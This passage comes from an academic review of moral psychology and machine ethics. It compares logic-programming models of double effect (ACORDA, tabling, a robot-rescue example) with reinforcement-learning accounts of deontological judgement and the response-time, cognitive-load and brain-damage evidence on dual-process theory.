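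A penalty also separates breaking a rule from acting wrongly, because an action can incur the penalty and still be the best one available. A hard constraint would make every violation wrong. In an experiment reported in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (Nichols and Mallon, 2006), people distinguished between whether an action violates a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered.

Despite these gains, the program no longer implements the absolute version of double effect, and the penalty turns the alarm bell into one more quantity to be weighed. The program now does one calculation with two inputs, which takes the same number of steps whether the answer is yes or no. In dual-process theory, by contrast, a person who approves of pushing the man has to overcome a reaction that a person who refuses can follow.

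### Rules, emotion and stored answers

On the collaborative account, a deontological judgement does not come from emotion alone. *Rules* (Mallon and Nichols, 2010) discusses emotional theories of moral judgement in light of the older idea that moral rules drive it. The evidence includes two more experiments by Nichols and Mallon, which used versions of the dilemmas with as little emotional force as possible. Participants still showed a parallel asymmetry between the Switch-like and Footbridge-like cases. Strong emotion therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although it may still contribute in the original cases.

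People may follow such a rule without being able to state it. Cushman and colleagues describe a study of people who judged it permissible to kill the man as a side effect but not as a means, in two cases that were otherwise closely matched. Only three of the 23 justifications analysed stated a principle that distinguished the cases. In other research, many people could explain the distinction between harmful actions and harmful omissions, and those who could had relied on it more in their earlier judgements. Some deontological judgements therefore seem to involve explicit reasoning.

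Saptawijaya and Pereira represent the collaborative account with tabling. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*, explain the technique with a plane in a storm:

```
storm         ← cumulonimbus
hit_lightning ← storm, low_altitude
crash         ← hit_lightning, storm
```

The program first searches for an explanation of the storm. It finds that the plane flew into a cumulonimbus cloud, and stores that answer. To explain why lightning hit the plane, it assumes a low altitude, retrieves the stored explanation of the storm and combines the two. To explain the crash, it retrieves this combined answer and checks it against the stored explanation of the storm. The two are compatible, so the program does not have to recompute anything.

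In a moral program, the stored answers are decisions. Saptawijaya and Pereira compare retrieving a decision, which is fast and automatic, to intuition. The decision still fits the principle the program followed when it first worked it out, much as a quick refusal in Footbridge fits double effect. If the agent later gets a new goal, it can retrieve its old decisions and deliberate only about what is new.

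Tabling is a kind of collaboration, but it differs from the one Mallon and Nichols study, in which a rule and an emotion jointly produce a refusal. Tabling combines an old conclusion with new reasoning and involves no emotion. In *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that the role of emotions is not directly amenable to logic programming, "at least for now".

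The speed of retrieval is also a weak reason to identify it with intuition. In *Dual processes and moral rules*, Mallon and Nichols question whether conscious reasoning always takes a lot of resources, since reasoning from a moral rule already in mind may take very few. Someone who thinks "that would be murder, so no" has reasoned quickly without retrieving an earlier verdict on the same case.

### The robot and the princess

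Saptawijaya and Pereira's fullest example of tabling is a story about a robot that has to rescue a princess from a castle. The robot must defeat one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. Its survival value is 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja, and it counts a fight as survivable if the value is above 0.6. Its program contains two rules that can be switched on or off:

- The "utilitarian" rule: intend to save the princess by fighting a guard if the fight is survivable.
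- The "knight" rule: intend to save her by fighting a guard, whatever the risk.

The first rule is utilitarian only in name, because it is based on the robot's survival and not the guard's. As printed, it also accepts any fight above the threshold, so if both guards were beatable, it would not select the safer fight.

The story has four versions. With both rules off, the robot does not intend to save anyone. When the utilitarian rule is on, the robot decides to fight the ninja, and the program stores that decision.

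In the third version, the princess objects to killing a human being and imposes what Saptawijaya and Pereira call a "Gandhi" rule. The robot must now assume from the start that it will not fight the ninja. This assumption contradicts the stored decision, so the program cannot reuse it. Fighting the spider is below the threshold, so the robot gives up the rescue.

The princess still wants to be saved, so in the last version she also switches on the knight rule. The robot now forms an intention to fight the spider, but it does not survive the fight. The utilitarian rule is still in the program but no longer restricts anything, because the knight rule alone is enough to produce the intention.

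In an earlier version of the story, two rules conflict directly. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, replace the spider with a second, stronger ninja, so the robot cannot save the princess without killing a human being. The program prefers scenarios that follow more moral rules, but no scenario follows both the knight rule and the ban on killing. The knight rule overrides the ban, and the robot fights the weaker ninja.

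In *Prospective Storytelling Agents*, Lopes and Pereira describe a more general default for such conflicts, which is to violate as few constraints and achieve as many goals as possible. Here the robot breaks one rule whether it kills a guard or abandons the princess, but killing a guard also achieves its goal.

Footbridge would have the same structure if a programmer added a rule requiring the bystander to save the five. Pushing the man would break one rule, and so would standing by, but pushing him would achieve the goal. The method that rescues the princess would therefore select pushing the man, which ACORDA's hard constraint forbids. Counting violations allows one rule to override another, as a finite penalty does, but it treats all violations as equally serious.

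The story shows that a logic program can change its moral rules and withdraw decisions that no longer fit them. But the princess decides which rules apply. The robot never does what a person would do if deliberation overrode an intuition, which is to examine the ban on killing and conclude that this case is an exception.

The robot's quick, stored answer in the example is to kill a human being for the sake of a rescue, which is not a deontological judgement. The robot reasons about the ban on killing only later, when the ban is added as a new condition. Tabling can store any kind of verdict, so it cannot explain why intuitive judgements would tend to be deontological, which is one of Greene's two claims.

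### Intuitions that reflection rejects

A table of stored answers does fit one feature of moral intuition. People often keep a verdict they cannot justify, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. In his best-known example, a brother and sister have sex in secret, use reliable contraception and suffer no harm. Many people insist that this is wrong but cannot give a general reason. A program that retrieved a stored verdict without its derivation would similarly give a verdict without reasons, although it could run its rules again to recover them.

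Other intuitions do not seem to have started as conclusions. Cushman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a word such as "often". The participants then read about a student council officer who often picks topics for discussion. Some judged him harshly, and one called him a "popularity-seeking snob". They are very unlikely to have once worked out that picking discussion topics is wrong and stored the answer, and a single flash of disgust is enough to explain the verdict.

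The table also cannot represent someone who has changed their mind but still has the old reaction, such as a person who decides on reflection that the brother and sister did nothing wrong, yet still feels that they did. QUALM uses incremental tabling, which updates stored answers when the information they depend on changes. This is desirable in software, but it prevents the disagreement between intuition and reflection that a dual-process model is supposed to explain.

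A programmer could allow that disagreement by letting some stored answers go out of date. The old verdict would then conflict with the result of fresh reasoning, and the program would need a way to resolve the conflict. But every intuition would still have begun as a deliberate conclusion. Reinforcement learning avoids this restriction because the agent can learn an action's value from past results and store it without reasoning about the action.

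### What the programs prove

Saptawijaya and Pereira describe their results as a "proof of possibility" and do not claim that people's minds run anything like ACORDA. They set out to match only the majority's verdicts, so it would be unfair to fault them for not predicting how many people push the man.

The objection about the fixed order of the stages still applies, because dual-process theory is a claim about how people reach verdicts. A program that returns the right verdicts without any competition does not model the version of the theory in which intuition and deliberation compete. The two stages in ACORDA would work equally well for programming a moral constraint against killing, so someone could have written them without knowing about dual-process theory.

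Other logic programs could avoid this limitation. Saptawijaya and Pereira allow preferences to use any utility function, so a programmer could replace the constraint with a penalty inside the preference stage. To keep two separate processes, the programmer could instead write one set of rules against pushing the man, another for pushing him, and a third to resolve the conflict. The third set would have to specify when the rules against pushing are overridden, and neither ACORDA's trolley programs nor the princess story contains a psychological account of that.

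## Learned action values and predicted consequences

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and punishments, can model intuitions without assuming that they begin as stored conclusions. Cushman (2013) and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, use this idea to recast Greene's dual-process theory. They propose that deontological judgements draw on values attached to actions, and that utilitarian judgements draw on predictions of their consequences.

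Cushman wanted to replace the contrast between emotion and cognition because each side of a dilemma involves both. Calculating that five is more than one gives people a reason to push the man only if they care about the five, and the reaction against pushing depends on an unconscious analysis of the action.

### Two ways to value an action

A model-based agent has a causal model of the world, which it searches for the consequences of each action. It values an action *a* by its expected utility over the possible outcomes *o*, as in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model:

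V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The search can look many steps ahead, but it becomes very expensive when there are many possible sequences of actions.

A model-free agent stores a single number, Q(s, a), for each action in each situation or "state" *s*. After acting, it compares the reward *r* with the stored value and corrects that value by a fraction α of the difference:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r − Q(s, a))

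In Cushman's example, the stored value is 1.3 and the reward is 2.0. The value then rises to 1.5, so α is about 0.29.

Many rewards arrive only after several actions. To deal with this, the agent can treat reaching a state with a valuable action in it as a reward in itself. In a simple version of the rule, where s′ is the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Suppose an agent is exploring a grid, the learning rate α is 0.5, and moving east from square 24 earns a reward of 10. After the agent first makes this move, the move's value rises from 0 to 5. The next time the agent moves east from 23 to 24, that move gains a value of 2.5, although it earned no reward. Eventually a series of moves with positive values leads to the reward, but the agent has no record of where any of them leads.

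An experiment with rats distinguishes the two methods. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing. Pressing still has a high stored value, although a model-based calculation would show that it leads only to unwanted food. Under other conditions the rat presses less, as the model-based method predicts, so rats seem to use both methods.

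Cushman thinks people learn a negative value for pushing others in much the same way, from playground fights that end in tears and scolding. Throwing a switch has no such history. The predicted consequences therefore favour acting in both Footbridge and Switch, but the learned value strongly opposes only the push. Learned values depend on context, so swinging a hammer can have a positive value when the target is a nail and a negative value when it is a shin.

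Cushman also uses the model to explain why people judge poisoning someone more harshly than withholding an antidote. Punishment mainly lowers the value of the punished action and does little to raise the value of doing nothing. Omissions therefore have no strong negative learned value, and people need to think about their consequences to condemn them fully. In a brain-imaging study that Cushman cites, activity in regions involved in cognitive control rose with condemnation of harmful omissions but not of harmful actions.

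### Turning values into a choice

Crockett adds a third, "Pavlovian" system, which produces reflex-like approach and withdrawal. People can learn what predicts something bad, but their response to the prediction is fixed and is often to hold back from acting. Holding back is usually sensible when some available actions might end badly.

Computational models of this kind add up the three values for each action:

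Q(a) = Q_model-based(a) + Q_model-free(a) + Q_Pavlovian(a)

The softmax rule then turns the totals into probabilities of choosing each action:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions *b*. The parameter β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest total.

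Crockett gives no numbers for the trolley cases, so the values here are illustrative. If saving five people is worth +5, one death −1 and doing nothing 0, then pushing the man and dropping him through a trapdoor both have a model-based value of 4. In Greene's 2009 study of personal force, about 31% of people approved of pushing and 60% of using the trapdoor. With β set to 1, the softmax rule gives these shares as probabilities if the model-free and Pavlovian values add up to −4.8 for pushing and −3.6 for the trapdoor.

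Crockett expects a difference in this direction because pushing people has had worse outcomes in the past and brings to mind frightened faces, screams and gore. But two adjustable numbers can reproduce any two percentages, so the fit is evidence for this explanation only if researchers can measure the values separately from the verdicts they are supposed to explain.

### Cutting the search short

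Crockett also uses the Pavlovian system to help explain why people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Searching through possible consequences is a series of mental actions, which a reflex can also suppress. When the search reaches something bad, the mind tends to abandon that branch, which Crockett calls pruning, so whatever lies further along it counts for less.

In Switch, the man's death and the rescue are on separate branches, so pruning the death leaves the rescue untouched. In the trapdoor case, the rescue lies beyond the death, so pruning reduces the weight of both. If a pruned branch keeps 0.2 of its weight, the values are:

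| | Harm as a side effect (Switch) | Harm as a means (trapdoor) |
|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| With pruning | 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 4.8 | 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8 |

This explanation is elegant because a general habit of thought produces the pattern of double effect without any rule about means. It also gives Loop the same score as the trapdoor, since the trolley has to hit the man before the five are safe. People do accept the sacrifice in Loop less often than in Switch.

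But pruning alone cannot explain refusal. The means case never scores below 0, the value of doing nothing, however little weight the pruned branch keeps. Something else, such as a learned aversion or a reflex against acting, has to lower the total below 0.

The result also depends on counting the rescue as a gain. Suppose the modeller counts only deaths, so that doing nothing is worth −5 and acting is worth −1. All these outcomes are bad, so pruning reduces them to −1 and −0.2. Acting is then better by 0.8 whether the death is a means or a side effect. The problem of closeness also returns. If the modeller separates the collision from the death, as Mikhail does, the death moves to a side branch and the trapdoor scores 4.8, unless the collision is bad enough to trigger pruning on its own.

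Cushman explains the same difference through learning. People can learn values for choosing goals as well as for bodily movements. Someone making coffee, for example, may learn that "get milk" is a good subgoal. Using a person to stop a trolley requires the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually led to distress and reprimands. The Switch case requires only the subgoal "divert the trolley", which has not usually led to either.

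In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) objects that this compares the wrong pair of actions. The bystander in Switch also knows that a person will die. The relevant comparison is between harming someone as a goal and doing something one foresees will harm them, and the victim suffers equally in both. Cushman therefore needs to show either that the model-free system ignores foreseen side effects, or that people get into more trouble for intended harm than for foreseen harm.

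Ayars doubts both. Experiments by Cushman and Adam Morris in 2015 found that people attach learned values to reaching a goal, but the goals were also foreseen results, so the experiments cannot show that people don't attach such values to side effects. People are also punished for side effects they foresee, as when someone is told off for grabbing an item from a shelf knowing that others will fall and break. Children do learn that "I didn't mean to" can be an excuse, but it usually works for accidents, not for damage they foresaw. Crockett's explanation avoids this objection because it does not require people to have learned different values for the two kinds of harm.

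### Aversion to harmless acts

If actions have values of their own, performing a typically harmful action should feel bad even when it will hurt nobody. *Simulating murder* (Cushman and Gray, 2011) contrasts this "action aversion" with an aversion to the victim's suffering. In the experiment, some participants performed pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter or hitting a "leg" that they knew to be a plastic pipe. Others watched someone else perform them, or made similar movements with no violent meaning.

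The blood vessels in participants' extremities constricted more when they performed the attacks than when they watched them, which is a sign of greater aversion. Watching the attacks had no more effect than the neutral movements. Imagining an injured victim should have affected performers and watchers alike, so it cannot easily explain the difference. Performers could have worried more about what other people might think of them, but nobody was going to be hurt or punished.

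This shows that people dislike performing such actions, but not that the dislike affects their moral judgements. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, propose that it does, through "evaluative simulation", in which people judge an action by imagining how they would feel performing it. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, tested the link with two questionnaires. In one, participants reported how much it would upset them to perform harmless versions of violent actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. In the other, they reported how much it would upset them to see people suffer, for example by stepping on broken glass. They also judged how wrong it was to harm one person to save several.

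The correlations between these judgements and the two kinds of aversion were as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Action aversion | Outcome aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questionnaires just before the dilemmas | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Questionnaires two to three years after the dilemmas | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| A separate group for each questionnaire | 73 in each | 0.49 | 0.15 |

In the first experiment, each kind of aversion predicted condemnation even after the researchers controlled for the other. In the second, outcome aversion barely predicted condemnation once they controlled for action aversion. The long gap between the two sets of questions makes it unlikely that answering one influenced answers to the other.

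Concern for victims still seems to matter. In the second experiment, a standard measure of empathic concern also predicted condemnation, although participants had completed it in the same session as the dilemmas. In a fifth experiment, which varied the actions themselves, both aversion to performing them and the suffering they would cause made large, independent contributions to moral judgement. Reynolds and Conway (2018), in *Not just bad actions*, likewise argue that concern for bad outcomes contributes to condemning harm. The evidence supports including action aversion alongside empathy in an explanation of deontological judgement.

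The correlations also do not establish the direction of influence. Ayars points out that people strongly committed to a rule against harming others might both condemn the sacrifice and hate pretending to stab someone. None of the questionnaires measured how people had acquired their aversions. Miller and Cushman draw their strongest evidence for evaluative simulation from sibling incest, where people's own aversion predicts how harshly they judge others. But Cushman accepts that this aversion is at least partly innate, so an aversion to an action does not have to come from model-free learning.

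### Learning to avoid shocking other people

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, measured learning directly. They analysed data from 36 people, who each completed 272 trials of a two-step task while trying to avoid electric shocks. The shocks were for the participant in half the trials and for a stranger in the other half. Participants knew that 10% of the shocks they accumulated would be delivered at the end.

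On each trial, participants first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one coloured zone about 70% of the time and to another about 30% of the time. There, they chose between two more pictures and found out whether their choice led to a shock. The chance of a shock from each of these pictures drifted throughout the task.

Suppose a picture usually leads to the blue zone, but this time leads to the yellow zone and a shock. A model-free learner avoids that picture next time, because choosing it ended badly. A model-based learner chooses it again, because it is the best way to stay out of the yellow zone. How often people switch after common and rare transitions therefore shows how much they rely on each method. A weight ω expresses the balance:

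Q = ω × Q_model-based + (1 − ω) × Q_model-free

The average ω was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. In a separate analysis, they were more model-free for the stranger but no less model-based. The difference came mainly from switching more often after a choice that added a shock to the stranger's total. Response times did not differ, so participants probably were not paying less attention to the stranger's trials. Relying on model-free learning did not harm the stranger, since purely model-free and purely model-based agents accumulated similar numbers of shocks in simulations.

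Lockwood and colleagues also asked participants about "instrumental harm", meaning harm to some people for the sake of others. Participants who rejected it more strongly tended to be more model-free when protecting the stranger (r = 0.37). Cushman and Crockett's proposal predicts this result, but the evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory and, with 36 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.62. The questionnaire also mixes harm as a "necessary means" with deaths as collateral damage, so it cannot show whether model-free learning is related to the distinction between means and side effects.

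Another result from the same participants went against the proposal that model-free learning produces action aversion. They judged 23 violent actions that varied separately in how unpleasant they were to perform and how much suffering they caused. If the proposal were right, the more model-free participants should have based their judgements more on how unpleasant the actions were. Instead, participants who showed more signs of model-free learning were more sensitive to the victims' suffering. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that this is because model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes. That is true of their task, in which participants saw on each trial whether their choices had added a shock to the total, but a lifelong aversion to stabbing people may work differently.

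Patil and colleagues reported in 2021 that utilitarian judgements correlate with rational judgements in a range of non-moral tasks. This links utilitarian judgements to reasoning in general, but people can reason well without searching through a model of consequences. Damage to different brain regions shifts moral judgements in opposite directions, which suggests that separate processes contribute to them.

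### Acts that people have never performed

Very few people have pushed a man off a bridge or shot anyone, yet most dislike the idea. A system that learned only from a person's own actions could not explain this dislike. Cushman and Crockett each suggest ways around this problem.

People may carry over a value from a similar action, such as pushing another child. They may also learn by watching others, for example in films, or by being told what happens to people who do such things. Ayars considers the evidence for model-free learning from observation tentative. Some brain-imaging studies found the expected error signals when people watched others, but other studies did not, and the signals seem weaker than those that follow a person's own actions.

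Crockett's other suggestion is offline simulation, in which the model-based system imagines an action and its result, and the model-free system learns from the imagined result as if it were real. Suppose someone who has never held a gun repeatedly imagines shooting a person, with an outcome worth −10. If α is 0.5, the value of shooting falls from 0 to −5, then to −7.5, then to −8.75. The person now has a strong aversion to shooting someone, learned only from imagined outcomes. Like a decision stored by tabling, this value began in deliberation, but it is a number that changes gradually and doesn't record the reasoning.

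Simulation solves the problem of missing experience but leads to a prediction that looks doubtful. If pushing the man in Footbridge has an outcome worth +4 and the value of pushing him starts at −5, imagining the push once raises that value to −0.5, and imagining it again raises it to 1.75. Thinking about the case a few times should therefore remove the aversion, yet philosophers who have discussed it for decades still disagree about pushing. Crockett could reply that people also imagine the man's terror and their own guilt, but the theory would then need an account of what people simulate.

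Ayars notes that putting a substance in someone's drink has no history of ending badly, so the negative value must belong to a more abstract action such as "poison a person". But people can't recognise an action as poisoning unless they know what the substance will do. The supposedly model-free reaction to poisoning therefore depends on a causal model to identify the action, much as double effect depends on someone describing the case.

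### Aversion without condemnation

Ayars's most general objection is that people dislike doing many things they don't consider wrong. In one example, Sam is drinking his usual coffee in a café when a robber enters and threatens to shoot the customers. Model-free learning could make Sam hate going to cafés, but it would be strange if he began to disapprove of other people for going to them. The participants who smacked a baby doll against a table presumably did not think they had acted wrongly either.

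An aversion alone is not a moral judgement, and Ayars suggests that it becomes one when a person recognises that the action breaks a rule. People may condemn pushing the man because it both breaks a rule against intentional harm and feels terrible. Mallon and Nichols's account similarly combines rules and emotion. Ayars's proposal keeps a role for learned values but loses much of the theory's simplicity, because the model-free system was supposed to make a separate set of moral rules unnecessary.

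Ayars also asks whether people with different histories make different judgements. In a study of 8,778 people, men gave slightly more utilitarian answers than women to cases like Footbridge, even though boys use and watch more violence than girls and so might be expected to have learned a stronger aversion to pushing. This result counts less against the theory than it seems to, because exposure to violence is not the same as punishment for it. A boy who pushes another child and gets the toy learns that pushing gets him what he wants, and films often reward violent heroes. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure what followed the violence as well as how much of it people had seen.

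Ayars sees another reason to doubt the theory, which is that people's experiences vary widely but nearly everyone condemns pushing (about 90% in some surveys). But on Awad and colleagues' website about half the visitors accepted the sacrifice in Footbridge, so judgements do vary considerably, and differences in learning could explain why. Defenders could also say that a few bad experiences are enough to create the aversion. Without an estimate of how many, that reply would make the theory very hard to refute.

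Cushman's own test is whether people judge a typically harmful way of acting, such as pushing someone with one's hands, more harshly than an unusual one that involves the same force, such as pushing with one's buttocks. Ayars replies that the buttocks example is funny, which confounds the comparison, and that people in Greene's study disapproved of pushing the man with a pole about as much as pushing him by hand, although using a pole is unusual.

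### Duties, rights and reasons

A learned value can make someone behave as if they had a duty, but rewards and punishments can change the value without changing the duty. Suppose a prison guard dislikes beating prisoners, and then his superiors praise him every time he does it. Model-free learning gradually raises the value he assigns to beating them until the aversion is gone, but he still has a duty not to beat them. Cushman compares model-free values to rule utilitarianism because they compress past results into simple policies that tend to work well. But those results are rewards and punishments for the learner, which may have little to do with anybody else's welfare.

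Rights can also change immediately. When a lender cancels a debt or a patient consents to an injection, the duty ends at once, but a learned value changes only through further experience, real or simulated. For example, the experimenter in the pretend attacks had agreed to take part and was in no danger, yet firing the fake gun still felt bad. A programmer could include consent in the description of the state, so that "inject a willing patient" has its own value. The agent would then behave correctly in familiar cases, but it would still not represent the patient as the person who can give or withhold permission.

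Duties to act are also awkward for Cushman's account. If omissions have no learned value, the model-free system cannot directly produce condemnation of a parent who fails to feed a child or a man who watches someone drown. It can only attach a positive value to feeding or rescuing. The account attributes the full condemnation of omissions to model-based thinking, although many deontologists consider duties to act just as central as the ban on killing.

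A stored action value also isn't a reason that one person could give another. "Pushing people has usually gone badly for me" explains an aversion to pushing the man off the bridge, but not why pushing him is impermissible. Cushman suggests that this is why people often struggle to justify their verdicts. The verdict comes from the value of an action, but when asked to justify it, people search their causal model for a harmful outcome that may not exist.

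However, people also state and follow explicit rules about actions, such as bans on lying or eating pork, and applying them can take conscious effort. Cushman acknowledges that this does not fit a simple pairing of action values with automatic processes, and suggests two ways to reconcile them. Following a rule may become automatic with practice, or the model-free system may assign a value to the mental act of consulting the rule because doing so has been rewarded before. The second possibility could explain why someone thinks of the rule against lying at the right moment. The content of the rule, and any argument for it, would still have to come from outside the model-free system.

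## How competing responses are resolved: response times, brain damage and rival models

Crockett's equations predict how likely a person is to choose an action, but not how long the choice will take. Greene's theory originally predicted that deontological judgements would be fast and utilitarian ones slow, and many experiments have tested this by timing people's answers. But competition between two processes does not imply any particular response time unless the theory specifies how the competition ends. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that Greene and colleagues never specified this.

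### Race, wait or override

Suppose someone facing Footbridge has an intuitive process that favours refusing and takes 3 seconds on average, and a deliberative process that favours pushing and takes 6. The two processes are independent. Each one's chance of finishing in the next instant stays the same however long it has been running, so its finishing time varies a great deal.

In a race, the process that finishes first decides the answer. The results are:

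P(refuse) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

average response time = 1 / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2 seconds

The average response time is 2 seconds for both answers, because deliberation wins only when it happens to finish early. A slower process therefore doesn't have to produce slower answers. The processes also don't interfere with each other in a race. Someone with only the deliberative process would take 6 seconds on average, so adding the intuitive process makes the response quicker. If finishing times varied much less, intuition would win nearly every race and almost nobody would push.

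Alternatively, the person might wait for both processes to finish and then compare their verdicts. The slower of the two takes 7 seconds on average (3 + 6 − 2), whichever answer the person gives. This rule slows people down when the processes disagree, but it slows refusals as much as approvals. Quinlan and Cohen argue that Greene and colleagues needed such a rule to predict interference, and that it conflicts with their claim that refusals are quick.

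Refusals are quick and approvals slow if intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation sometimes starts afterwards and overrides it. Refusing then takes 3 seconds and pushing takes 9. The rules also differ in what they predict if a distracting task doubles the time that deliberation needs:

| How the competition ends | Refusing | Pushing | With the distracting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first process to finish decides | 2 s | 2 s | Both take 2.4 s, and pushing falls from 33% to 20% |
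| The person waits for both and compares | 7 s | 7 s | Both take 12.6 s |
| Deliberation sometimes overrides intuition | 3 s | 9 s | Refusing still takes 3 s, but pushing takes 15 s |

The override rule assumes that intuition cannot produce the utilitarian answer. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption "exclusivity" and argues that it makes it hard to explain why people ever start to deliberate. If intuition produces only one answer, the person has no reason yet to doubt it.

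### Are utilitarian answers slower?

In 2001 Greene and colleagues timed people's answers to "personal" dilemmas, such as Footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, such as Switch. People took much longer to call the sacrifice in a personal dilemma "appropriate" than to give any other kind of answer. Greene and colleagues compared this delay to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. They thought that people who approved of pushing had to overcome an emotional reaction against it.

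McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data dilemma by dilemma in 2009 and found that the effect came from a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the harm. Without those dilemmas, the predicted pattern disappeared, and people were simply slower to judge personal dilemmas than impersonal ones.

A few easy cases can have this effect because nearly everyone refuses in them. Suppose 100 people each judge the cases of the disliked boss and the crying baby. All of them refuse to kill the boss, each taking 3 seconds. They split evenly over smothering the baby, each taking 8 seconds whichever answer they give. The average approval then takes 8 seconds, while the average refusal takes (100 × 3 + 50 × 8) / 150 = 4.7 seconds. Approval looks much slower, although neither dilemma shows a difference in speed between the two answers.

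Greene largely accepted the criticism, but pointed to later work on personal dilemmas in which the two responses conflict strongly. Other studies have had inconsistent results. *Who shalt not kill?*, a 2008 study by Moore and colleagues, again found slower approvals than refusals in personal dilemmas, but the slowest answers were refusals in impersonal ones. In *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment* (2021), people took 6.6 seconds on average to accept doing harm and 2.9 seconds to refuse. Because these figures are averages across dilemmas, they are open to the same objection as the 2001 result. In *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (2024), people answered dilemmas like Footbridge about 1.2 seconds faster than dilemmas like Switch, so the supposed conflict did not slow them down overall.

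Bago and De Neys tested the override rule more directly in 2019. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then thought about the problem and answered again. Quinlan and Cohen report that about 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian, and 10% were deontological both times. Around 87% of the final utilitarian answers therefore followed a utilitarian first answer, so override can account for only the remaining 13%.

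This is strong evidence against the claim that utilitarian answers usually need slow correction. It is weaker evidence about Footbridge, because many of the dilemmas presumably provoked less resistance than pushing someone off a bridge. About 85% of final answers were utilitarian, compared with 51% for Footbridge on Awad and colleagues' website. The results also do not rule out a race in which a quick deliberative process sometimes produces the first answer.

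Gürçay and Baron proposed in 2017 that the utilitarian and deontological answers are usually both available from the start and that people compare the considerations behind them. On this account, response time depends on how difficult the comparison is. Baron and Gürçay's 2017 meta-analysis of response-time studies found no convincing evidence that a slow utilitarian process overrides a fast deontological one.

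### Load and time pressure

If utilitarian judgement needs effortful thought, a second task should interfere with it. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and colleagues showed people dilemmas one character at a time while digits scrolled past underneath. Participants under load had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that load slowed the 82 participants' utilitarian answers by 0.75 seconds but did not affect the speed of their deontological answers or how often they gave each kind.

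Of the three rules, only override predicts this pattern of response times, and only if load delays deliberation without making people abandon it. Under the race rule, load would slow both kinds of answer and reduce the number of utilitarian ones. But Greene and colleagues had predicted that load would make utilitarian answers slower "and/or" less frequent, so an effect on either measure would have counted as a success.

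Trémolière and Bonnefon found support for the other half of the prediction in 2014. Their participants had to remember a pattern of dots while deciding whether to kill one person to save either five or 500. High memory load reduced approval when the sacrifice saved five, but not when it saved 500. They concluded that an overwhelming benefit takes little effort to appreciate. Critics argue that, because the number of lives saved made a difference only under high load or time pressure, people seem to have been *more* responsive to the numbers when they had less capacity to think.

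In the largest study that Quinlan and Cohen discuss, by Tinghög and colleagues, neither cognitive load nor time pressure affected how often the more than 1,400 participants chose the sacrifice. Earlier, Suter and Hertwig had found that hurrying people made them less willing to endorse sacrifices in high-conflict personal dilemmas, as the theory predicts. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) still describes the evidence on load as disputed. Any effect on people's choices is probably small or depends heavily on the dilemma.

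More time can even have the reverse effect. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017) put people in a simulated car and gave them one or four seconds to decide whether to change lanes. They showed a bias against intervening only when they had four seconds. In most moral psychology experiments, even a hurried answer takes 8 to 10 seconds, so the theory may not apply to decisions this fast. But if the fastest process produced the refusal to intervene, the bias should have been easier to detect after one second than after four.

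### What the patients show

Greene revised his position in 2023. He had long thought of his two processes as fast and slow, but now accepted that neither response is reliably faster and that the idea of a head start may have to go. He still held that the processes are distinct and that one is recognisably more emotional and the other more rational. His main evidence was from people with brain damage:

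- Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, makes people much more likely to give utilitarian answers. Koenigs and colleagues reported this in 2007, and skin-conductance measurements showed that these patients also had weaker emotional responses.
- Damage to the hippocampus, which people use to remember and imagine events, makes deontological answers much more likely. McCormick and colleagues found this in 2016, and skin conductance and the patients' own reports suggested that emotion dominated their decisions. Another team found similar results in 2021, although a 2016 study by Craver and colleagues provides evidence on the other side.
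- Damage to the basolateral amygdala, which contributes to goal-directed decisions, also increases deontological answers, as van Honk and colleagues reported in 2022.

Greene thinks the distinction between model-free and model-based valuation explains these results particularly well. A patient who struggles to predict consequences should rely more on the action's learned value.

Evidence from patients with brain damage is better than brain scans for this purpose, because damage can show that a region contributes to a judgement and not just that it is active at the time. The 2001 scans were especially weak evidence because they compared types of dilemma, so they could not show that approving and refusing involve different regions. Many of the regions also contribute to a wide range of tasks, so inferring emotion or reasoning from their activity is risky.

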